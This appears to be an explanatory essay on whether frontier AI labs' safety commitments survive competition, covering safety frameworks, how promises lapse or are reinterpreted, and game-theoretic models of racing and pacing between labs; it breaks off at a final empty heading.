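# Competition between frontier AI labs and whether safety commitments hold when rivals do not share them

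## What have AI labs promised, and when does a promise count as holding?

Frontier labs are companies that develop AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In late 2026 they are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which makes the Grok models and now belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. All five have published promises to test their models for dangerous abilities and to hold a model back until they can protect against the danger. Some also refuse particular uses for any customer. They made these promises while competing with one another, and a lab that keeps them may lose time or sales to one that never made them.

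### What the labs compete for

Most customers want the best model they can afford, so labs compete most obviously on quality. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, combines results on coding, science, office work and general knowledge into a single score. On 27 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at 58, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 50. Anthropic and OpenAI models took the top five places. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46, the highest of any open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run).

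That order lasted about two weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th and Google released Gemini 4 Neon on the 18th, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark, which covers fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance. So Anthropic and OpenAI lead, Google is close, and which company ranks first depends on the benchmark and the week. Meta and xAI are harder to place. Grok 4.6 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in September, when Artificial Analysis still used an older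 version of its index. The selling point of Meta's recent Muse Ember is its low price of ten cents per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

A delay of a few weeks matters because models earn most of their revenue soon after release. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports, from the company's IPO prospectus, that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter. A lab that holds back a finished model for three months probably loses a good part of that model's highest-earning period. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) puts third-quarter 2026 revenue at about $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI, though the two companies have counted revenue differently.

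The revenue has to cover large bills for computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) says Anthropic has reported $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing. Parekh's *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026) puts OpenAI's commitments at about $750 billion and values each company at roughly $1.2 trillion. Much of what Anthropic owes falls due whether or not its models sell, so the company and its investors need it to stay near the front. Some of the money goes to competitors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, rent computing power to it and resell its models.

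Labs also compete for researchers. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* mentions the loss of key staff among the risks in Anthropic's prospectus. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. A researcher may leave a lab that has broken its promises or one that has fallen behind, so staff can push a lab either to keep its commitments or to keep up with its rivals. Governments are also large customers, and they have their own views on what a model should be allowed to do.

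### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

AI labs make their most detailed promises in safety frameworks, which are published policies that link what a model can do to the protections the lab must have in place before training it further or releasing it. The level of dangerous ability that triggers a requirement is called a capability threshold. The required protections, such as misuse filters, security against theft, and monitoring, are called safeguards.

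OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons ties a promise about release to a test of what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reproduces the threshold. Before releasing a new model, OpenAI tests whether it gives a novice (someone with only basic training in a relevant field) meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. If it does, OpenAI rates the model High and promises not to release it until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A more severe level, Critical, covers among other things a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. For models at this level, OpenAI promises safeguards during development as well, even if it has no plans to release them.

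OpenAI compares its model with the tools of 2021, so its threshold does not change if a rival starts selling a dangerous model in 2026. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. On a literal reading, the answer could become no if a rival has an equally capable model. Meta's wording points toward marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what already exists, and a lab that reasons this way partly ties its threshold to its competitors' behaviour.

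Safeguards sometimes lead a lab to sell one model as two products. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Any paying customer can use Fable, which has strong filters against misuse, while only organisations that pass Anthropic's checks can use Mythos, which has fewer filters. OpenAI similarly restricts GPT-6 Cyber, a model that found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, to approved security customers.

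In December 2025 METR found that the frameworks of all five frontier labs set capability thresholds and conditions for holding back a release. All except xAI's also set conditions for halting development, though in 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause.

### Alone, conditionally or together

A unilateral commitment is a promise that a lab says it will keep whatever its rivals do. A conditional commitment applies only if rivals do the same, or lapses if they do not. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company's October 2026 prospectus as making one of each. In his reading, Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators without waiting for other labs. These are outside experts who work inside a lab with access like an employee's and check whether it does what it promised. On pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can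 keep up, he finds that Anthropic will go further only if the whole industry does.

Several labs can also sign a joint pledge, usually with a government as host. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House voluntary commitments in July 2023. Eight more signed that September and Apple the following July, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). xAI is not among the sixteen. Signing together does not settle what a lab may do if another signatory breaks its promises or a company that never signed catches up. A joint pledge can therefore be unilateral or conditional in practice, and the signatories may not agree on which.

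Promises also differ in subject. Safety frameworks cover dangerous capabilities and take effect when a test shows that a model has one. Other promises cover permitted uses and take effect when a customer asks for a use the lab has ruled out. Many of these are called red lines, meaning things a lab says it will not do or allow under any circumstances, though labs also use the phrase for a level of danger they say they will not cross. The best-known case is Anthropic's refusal to let its models serve mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this refusal led President Trump to order federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using the company's technology.

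A less careful rival strains promises about capabilities and promises about uses in different ways. Promises about capabilities usually aim at an outcome, such as keeping expert help with a pathogen out of most people's reach. If a rival releases an unprotected model that gives the same help, the strict lab's filters prevent much less harm, and its managers can argue in good faith that their restraint no longer does any good. Promises about uses are often about the lab's own conduct. A doctor who refuses to take part in executions still has her reason for refusing when the prison finds another doctor. Likewise, a company that refuses to help build autonomous weapons still has its reason when a rival agrees to help, although it may lose a very large customer all at once.

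### The cost test

A promise holds if the lab keeps it while a rival does not, and loses something significant by doing so. Suppose a shopkeeper promises to close on Sundays in a town where every shop does the same. His neighbours only begin to learn how much the day off means to him when the shop across the road starts opening and he stays shut, even though he loses customers to it.

Many safety promises go a long time without requiring a lab to give anything up. OpenAI rated its o1-preview and o1-mini models Medium for biological risk, one level below High. Its promise to hold back a High model did not yet restrict it, so its record of compliance was weak evidence that the promise would hold.

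Outsiders can measure some of what a lab gives up to keep a safety promise. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters blocked some of the testers' questions. Artificial Analysis recorded the model passing about 8 percent of the tasks in its index to an older, weaker model, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic has since made the filters more precise, and says Fable 5.2 triggers about 55 percent fewer blocks on legitimate requests. A promise can therefore become easier to keep while its wording stays the same, so keeping the filters on in June was stronger evidence of a lab's commitment than keeping them on in November.

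A lab's statements about what it gives up for safety are weaker evidence. Yeni Safak reports that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that safety precautions may make it slower to improve its models than rivals who accept no such limits. But companies put into a prospectus whatever might go wrong, so the warning does not show that this has happened. Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates how much the company would give up for safety. Keeping a promise may also benefit a lab by attracting cautious customers or idealistic staff. A lab that gains more than it loses by keeping a promise will presumably go on keeping it, but that does not show what it would do if the gains stopped.

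The test works poorly for conditional commitments. If Anthropic says it will slow down only when others do, and others do not, it can continue at full speed without breaking its word. Useful questions about these commitments are whether the lab reported honestly on whether the condition was met, and whether its offer influenced any other lab.

### How a promise fails

The simplest way for a promise to fail is for the lab to break it. A lab with OpenAI's threshold would do so if its own testers rated a model High and it released the model that week with no extra protection. Outsiders might not find out for a long time, because the company holds the test results. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Developers still define their own thresholds, though, so the law probably does more to deter them from breaking a promise than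 from writing a weaker one.

A lab can also reinterpret a promise without changing its wording. OpenAI, for example, has to decide what counts as "meaningful" help and when a risk is "sufficiently" small. A lab with similar wording might hold a model back because its filter misses one dangerous request in a hundred, then six months later, when a rival's model is selling well, accept a filter that misses one in ten. Its policy would be unchanged, so an outside critic would have no wording to cite against it.

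A promise can lapse without anyone deciding to break it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined them later. In December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies that had published one. The other eight had not kept their promise, and at least four of them had made it nineteen months earlier.

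Rewriting is the hardest to judge, because labs have good reasons to revise their policies as they learn more, and all twelve of those frameworks provide for updates. A rewrite counts as a failure when the new version requires less of the lab and the reason is competition. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* describes a mixed case. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep every prompt and response from its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days, to check for misuse. Business customers disliked the rule, and Anthropic listed the rule as a risk to its success, particularly if other providers offered to store nothing. OpenAI made that offer in August. Less than a month later Anthropic said it was working on a replacement, and in November it began letting business customers keep the 30 days of data on their own servers. Its automated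 checks still scan for signs of cyberattacks and alert both Anthropic and the customer, but Anthropic can no longer see the data behind an alert.

The June rule was more a company policy than a pledge, and a fair amount of it survives. But Anthropic accepted less visibility into what its most capable models are doing after OpenAI had offered customers something easier. By the cost test, the original rule held for about three months after OpenAI's August offer, then partly failed in November.

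## Why does competition push even careful labs to take risks?

A lab can sincerely intend to follow its safety policy and still have reason to cut corners when a rival does. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains how and when this happens. Its models are far simpler than the AI industry, and they reach different conclusions, mostly because they make different assumptions about who can cause a disaster and how much a lab gains by being first.

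### Two labs and a shortcut

Suppose two labs each choose whether to work carefully or fast. If both make the same choice, they split the market and earn 50 each. If only one goes fast, it earns 70 and the careful lab earns 10. Each fast lab also adds d percentage points to the probability of a disaster that would subtract 100 from each lab's earnings. On average, then, each lab loses d if one lab goes fast and 2d if both do. The table shows one lab's expected earnings, after these losses, at three values of d.

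| | d = 10 | d = 30 | d = 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labs careful | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| This lab fast, rival careful | 60 | 40 | 25 |
| This lab careful, rival fast | 0 | −20 | −35 |
| Both labs fast | 30 | −10 | −40 |

When d is 10, a lab does better by going fast whatever its rival does. Against a careful rival it gets 60 instead of 50, and against a fast one it gets 30 instead of 0. Both labs reason this way, so both go fast and get 30 each when they could have had 50. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A joint pledge to be careful doesn't change these payoffs, so each lab still gains by breaking it. A fine of a little over 10 would stop a lab from cheating on a careful rival. But in this example, a lab that keeps a unilateral commitment gives up 30 if its rival goes fast, so keeping it careful would take a fine of more than 30, or managers willing to accept that loss to keep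 their word.

When d is 30, each lab wants to match the other. A lab with a careful rival gets 50 by being careful and 40 by going fast, while a lab with a fast rival gets −20 by being careful and −10 by going fast. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, and each will settle for a hare if he doubts the other. Neither lab gains by switching alone when both are careful or when both are fast, so the outcome depends on how much they trust each other. If a lab thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, being careful is the better choice when p is greater than (40 − d)/20. That threshold is 50 percent at d = 30, 75 percent at d = 25 and 25 percent at d = 35. Conditional commitments suit this situation well, because a lab that says "we will be careful if you are" is describing what it would do anyway, and saying so may be enough to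 reassure its rival.

When d is 45, a lab does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. If the rival is fast, a careful lab loses 35, but it would lose 40 by going fast too.

The market and any promises the labs have made are the same in all three columns, so whether a promise holds depends on how dangerous the labs believe fast work to be. Nobody can measure d before a disaster, so each lab acts on its own estimate. The rival's estimate matters too. Suppose a lab believes d is 30 and knows its rival believes d is 10. The rival will go fast whatever the first lab does, so the first lab's best reply is to go fast as well. It would then drop its promise even though its own estimate of the danger had not changed.

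Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic doubts that the prisoner's dilemma fits today's labs. In the 2026 essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher argues that it no longer fits once people take the danger seriously. In the essay's model, two sides each choose whether to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Winning has value W, doom has value −D, and nobody building has value 0. A mutual pause is stable, meaning neither side gains by building alone, when the probability of doom is above W/(W + D). For someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10 percent, and for someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad, it is 1 percent. The essay reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Elon Musk have both put the probability at 10 percent or more.

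One reader objected that a lab's leader may expect superintelligence to save them from dying of old age, which would make winning worth much more to them and raise the threshold. The essay's model also differs from the two-lab example when a rival has already started. In the essay's model, only the winner's AI can cause doom, so joining the race does not add to the danger and is the best reply unless doom is certain. In the two-lab example, every fast lab adds danger, which is why care can be the better choice at d = 45 whatever the rival does. Both models describe a single choice, but Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that rivals who face each other month after month can sometimes hold back without an agreement, though hidden progress makes this harder.

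### How much safety to give up

Labs usually decide how much care to take, such as whether to test for four weeks or three, or how many harmless requests a filter may block. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice with n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability c between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

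"Racing to the Precipice" models a race in which a team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The enmity, e, runs from 0 for a team that does not mind who wins to 1 for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Another number, µ, measures how much skill affects who wins. When µ is large, a team gains little by skimping on precautions, because differences in skill mostly decide the race.

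When none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team, and another team's win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the hostility between teams. The expected gain from cutting safety is therefore ε × se/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). Safety falls as the number of rivals grows, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks, and it falls as hostility grows, because each team has more to gain by winning.

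If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses safety level s = x/k, where k = en − e + 1, so the weakest teams take the greatest risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses safety level Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. To overtake the leader, the second team would then have to cut its safety so far that winning would be worth no more to it than letting the leader win.

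| What teams know | Winner's safety level | Probability of disaster | Holds while µ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) | en |
| Only their own | x/k | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) | k |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) | e |

Above those limits, some or all teams can choose total safety, and the risk keeps falling as µ grows. When µ is 2, the probabilities of disaster are as follows.

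| | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Reducing hostility between teams always lowers the risk. Adding teams usually raises it, though there is an exception when skill counts for a lot and teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

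The odd result is that disaster is least likely when nobody knows how anyone is doing, and usually most likely when everybody does. A leader that sees a rival just behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Armstrong and his co-authors describe a race to the bottom, in which rivals lower their standards in turn because each fears losing to the least careful. Frontier labs are close to the worst case here because they see each other's scores on public tests within days, and Anthropic and OpenAI were almost level in October 2026.

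That result depends heavily on the assumption that even the smallest lead wins the race outright, though. In the real market, coming second still pays, as OpenAI's revenue shows. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, studies races in which a small lead only improves the odds of winning. In these races, learning each other's positions makes rivals compete less if they are far apart and harder if they are close. The paper also finds that races are usually more dangerous when small leads count for more.

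Some experimental evidence suggests that laggards take the most risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put players in a short race with a choice between safe and unsafe development. Players' choices depended on their opponent's actions and their own position in the race, and falling behind pushed them toward the unsafe option. The researchers found these patterns in unplanned, exploratory analysis. Players also risked only their own payoff, whereas a careless lab endangers other people too, so we can probably learn more from the experiment about the wish to catch up than about how people treat a shared danger.

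### What the pressure is made of

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) tries to measure how much each source of pressure contributes. In its model, three labs start with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and race to build one that surpasses top human experts in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time to reduce the danger at each step. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

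Gan asks how much safer one more month of delay would have to make things before a lab would accept it. He measures safety by the cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk over the whole period, and a racing lab demands a cut of 8.3 percentage points. To give a sense of the size, if all three labs took the month together and it cut the hazard by that much, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe would fall to about 73 percent. The 8.3 has three parts:

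- Impatience accounts for 0.25. The lab would rather have its money sooner, at an interest rate of 3 percent a year.
- Harm that falls on others accounts for 0.50. A lab's speed endangers the value of all three labs, and the lab counts only its own third.
- The contest for commercial leadership accounts for 7.5. Arriving earlier improves the lab's chance of winning the prize, at its rivals' expense.

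If a single rule set the pace for all three labs, only the 0.25 would remain. The labs would arrive together, so none could gain on the others, and the pace would reflect the danger to everyone. Gan calculates that they would then cut capability research from 50 percent of their computing power to 0.06 percent. They would still arrive, because their stock of chips keeps growing, but it would take 69 months instead of 18. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 6 percent.

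Nobody has observed these numbers. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research. He then sets the strength of the contest so that his model matches that assumption. The 7.5 is therefore whatever remains after accounting for impatience and harm to others. His fitted contest is not wildly unrealistic, since a lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time. I would keep the weaker finding, that impatience and the harm to others that labs don't count are together much too small to explain racing that fast despite so much danger.

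The contest's share of the extra risk also depends on which cause is removed first. If Gan removes the contest first, 91 percent of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule disappears. If he removes the uncounted harm first, the contest accounts for only 39 percent. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other: a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates gives every reason to hurry three times as much weight relative to that danger.

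If the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent instead of 75, the demand falls from 8.3 to 1.7, and the contest explains less than half the difference when the two orders are averaged. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of only 5 to 10 percent. Below about 12 percent, impatience and uncounted harm are enough in his model to push labs past the pace he assumes, even without a contest. So the contest matters most if the danger is great.

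Extra safety work does not slow the race in Gan's model. When every lab must spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, the labs also raise the share they spend on research from 50 percent to 75. The risk drops only to 54 percent, because the faster research offsets part of the added safety. Real labs might behave differently, since labs in the model earn nothing from customers during the race and so lose no income by taking computing power from them. But a lab could fully keep a promise about safety spending and still go faster because of it.

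### When the size of the disaster drops out

In the two-lab example, a big enough danger makes both labs careful. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this fails in a race to be first with artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches or beats people at most kinds of thinking. In his model, two players each decide whether to deploy first or be left behind. Deploying the AI costs I. With probability π the AI is safe and worth V. If it is unsafe, each player loses D, whoever deployed it. The player who deploys second gets a share S of the prize.

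Deploying first is worth (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Following is worth SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster is the same whether a player deploys first or follows, so it cancels when the player compares the two. Suppose V is 60, I is 10, D is 100, the AI has a 50% chance of being safe, and the loser gets nothing. Deploying first is worth 30 − 50 − 10 = −30 and following is worth −50, so deploying first is better by 20. If D were 1,000, the values would be −480 and −500, and the difference would still be 20.

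With these numbers, a player wants to go first whenever the AI is worth more than 20. If the loss from a disaster (D) is 100, the player expects a net gain only if the AI is worth more than 120. Between 20 and 120, the player races despite expecting a net loss, a range Tan calls the "suicide region". A larger D widens this range because racing still starts at 20.

A lab that thinks itself safer than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it gives its rival's AI only a 40 percent chance of being safe, following is worth −60, and the advantage of deploying first grows from 20 to 30. Tan calls the extra 10 a "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the disaster. So the lab most worried about catastrophe and most confident it can avoid one can be the most eager to race. Tan cites Amodei's argument for keeping Anthropic at the frontier as an example.

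The disaster cancels out of Tan's comparison because he assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys at once and just as dangerously, so waiting makes no one safer. It would not cancel if waiting persuaded the rival to wait too, or if a second deployment added its own danger. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, where two countries choose between a baseline programme and an accelerated one that produces a riskier AGI. Cooperation becomes more stable in their model once the perceived downsides of accelerating outweigh the advantage of being first. Tan replies that they describe a choice made before the race begins, while he describes a race already under way. I doubt that settles the matter for frontier labs, which release a new model every few months and can choose again each time.

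In Tan's model, a larger penalty would make players wait longer if it fell only on the player who deploys an unsafe AI, because it would not cancel out of the equations. If the loser got half the prize, players would have no reason to hurry. AI companies already share the market to some degree, so today's competition probably resembles his model less than a race to a single decisive invention would.

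### More rivals, and one that holds back

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, analyze firms that divide their resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety. They find that when the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry moves resources from safety to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

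They also find that firms expect to gain from AGI when there are fewer than a critical number of them, but above that number they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This is close to Tan's reasoning, but here it applies only above the critical number of firms. Extra resources for each firm always speed up AGI, but they lower the risk of catastrophe below that same number and raise it above.

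Gan also finds that more labs mean more risk, though he assumes each new lab brings its own computing power. With two labs in his model, the labs put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. With four, they go as fast as they can and face an 81 percent chance. The two papers find that more labs increase risk for different reasons, and that agreement makes me more inclined to believe the result than either calibration alone would.

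Models differ on how much one careful lab can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a firm that credibly commits to going slower should lead its rivals to slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. In Gan's model, when one of three labs cuts its research to the 0.06 percent that a common rule would set, the other two cut theirs from 50 percent to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 percent to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

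When one lab slows down, its rivals might speed up. Each rival becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to be careful. But it is also in a closer race with fewer opponents, so it gains more from each month of speed. With three labs, the incentive to be careful is stronger if the prize for leading is worth more than three times what each lab would have without it. If the prize is smaller, a modest slowdown by one lab makes the others go faster.

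## When can rivals hold back without a binding agreement?

Most of the games so far are played once, so a lab that cheats on a careful rival keeps its gain and never faces that rival again. Real labs release models every few months and watch each other's releases, so if one cheats, the others can respond by speeding up too.

Take the two-lab example with mild danger (d = 10), where each lab gets 50 if both are careful, 60 if it alone goes fast and 30 if both go fast. Suppose the labs now face this choice every quarter, and each intends to be careful until the other goes fast, then go fast for good. A lab that breaks ranks gains 10 this quarter and loses 20 in every later one. If it values next quarter's money at δ times this quarter's, it does better by staying careful when

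10 ≤ 20δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 1/3

Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. The threat is believable without a contract because a lab facing a fast rival would go fast anyway. But the strategy works only if the rival notices cheating. If a lab cheats unseen for a year, it collects 60 in each of four quarters instead of just one, and δ has to be at least 0.76. The strategy also depends on labs expecting the race to continue, since a lab that thinks its next model will settle it has little reason to fear what rivals do afterwards. Even when restraint can last, racing can too, because neither lab gains by being careful alone.

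### Racing and pacing

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026) models this idea by making danger depend on how far AI capability is ahead of safety. Two labs each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and a lab's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing things like the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1 whatever the labs do. There is no danger while the more capable lab is at or below the threshold. Once that lab is above it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both labs' profits. A pause doesn't remove this danger immediately, because existing models stay above the threshold until safety catches up.

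A lab's own progress raises its profits at rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, with α larger than β. Both labs discount future profits at rate r. Suppose they start level, exactly on the threshold. Per unit of current profit, each lab's future is worth

Both race forever: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

Both pace, moving at speed g along the threshold: 1/(r − g(α − β))

Here λ is the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as bad as the actual danger does. If the danger is the same everywhere above the threshold, λ is simply that rate. Two cutoffs then decide what can last:

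- Below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing can last.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing can last.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing can last and permanent racing by both labs cannot.

The cutoffs differ because a lab loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. If both labs slow from racing to pacing, each gives up some of its own growth but is hurt less by its rival's growth, so each loses (1 − g)(α − β). If the rival keeps racing, the lab that slows down loses (1 − g)α. The difference, (1 − g)β, is larger when labs take more business from each other.

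With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has fitted them to real labs. The last column of values is for a lab that paces while a rival far behind it races.

| Effective hazard | Both race | Both pace | Leader paces, distant rival races | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing only |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Either |
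| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Either |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 0.3, a lab can leave any pacing arrangement and guarantee itself a payoff of at least 0.435 by racing, whatever the other lab does, so pacing cannot last. At 0.9, both labs would be about 16 percent better off pacing than racing. But a lab that expects its rival to race gets 0.345 by racing too and less by holding back, so the labs can also end up in a race that neither wants. At 1.2, the danger is great enough that a leader gains by holding at the threshold even if its rival keeps advancing, so permanent racing cannot last.

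### Who pauses

When one lab is ahead in the pacing outcome, the leader holds back while the follower races to catch up. The leader may race some distance above the threshold before it pauses. The follower has good reason not to slow down too, because the leader would then have to wait longer, which makes waiting less attractive.

In the example with a hazard of 0.9, suppose the leader is exactly on the threshold and the follower is 0.1 units of capability behind. If the leader paces, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader's future is then worth 0.370 if both pace and 0.340 if the follower keeps racing, compared with 0.345 if the leader races from the start. Pacing therefore risks a loss of 0.005 for a gain of 0.025, so it is worthwhile if the chance that the follower will also pace is more than about one in six. This is fairly encouraging for a leader, but it depends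 on the lead being small to begin with.

Labs level with each other race below the threshold, pace on it and pause a little above it. If they are too far above it, they keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would expose them to danger for a long time while they earned less. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the labs pause only if safety will catch up within about 0.12 units of time, roughly an eighth of the time a racing lab takes to gain one unit of capability. Labs in this model can therefore agree on restraint early but not later, even though the danger is the same or worse.

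### Why faster safety research need not end the race

Faster safety progress (a higher g) favours pacing because it lowers both cutoffs. But labs can still have a reason to race even when safety moves nearly as fast as a racing lab. A lab that races then barely gets ahead of safety, so the extra danger from racing shrinks along with the extra profit.

Suppose the danger rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold. With the α, β and r used above, if safety moves at half speed, a race can last when the danger rises by less than about 7.5 per unit of distance. That limit falls to 4 as safety approaches full speed. Faster safety research therefore reduces the danger needed to make labs hold back, but some races can last even when safety almost keeps up.

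Patience also favours pacing, because a patient lab gives more weight to the greater dangers that come later in a race. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α and pacing leaves each lab at least as well off as racing, labs can also pace forever by threatening to race if any of them stops. But when danger is below the lower cutoff and labs discount the future heavily enough, no threat prevents the race, because they worry too much about immediate losses to rivals and too little about disaster.

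Cooperation between the labs isn't always safe, either. If they are patient enough, both can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. The model leaves the wider harm from a disaster out of the labs' profits, so an arrangement that suits both labs may still leave everyone else exposed to one.

### What hidden capabilities do

Labs use their newest models internally before the public sees them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this with a fixed lag, L. A new model earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only after L units of time. A lab can therefore race in secret at top speed, set to 1, while its rival holds back at speed g. By the time the rival responds, the lab has a lead of (1 − g)L, which the rival can't close because both labs are then racing at top speed.

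Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can last at any lag, because a lab would hold back even from a rival that raced. Between the cutoffs, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above and a constant hazard, pacing can survive a lag of up to about 0.09 units of time when the hazard is 0.6, and up to about 0.61 when it is 0.9. A longer lag gives a lab that cheats a bigger lead, but a higher hazard makes that lead less valuable.

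If there is any lag, racing together can also last at every level of danger, at least under the looser definition of equilibrium the paper uses for this case. So prompt disclosure can make restraint possible but does not guarantee it. The paper suggests that labs could shorten the lag by letting embedded evaluators track their internal progress, one of several practical ways to reveal hidden work.

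The opposite extreme would be for every lab to publish its capability research immediately. Gan finds that labs would then slow to the pace that a common rule would set, since no lab could get ahead and each lab's research would raise the danger of its own models as much as everyone else's. In Gan's model, labs choose a fixed share of computing power for the whole race and cannot retaliate, so the slowdown does not depend on threats. Real open releases come late, leave some research private and reach foreign rivals, so they would slow the race by less.

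### Trust, and the temptation to go second

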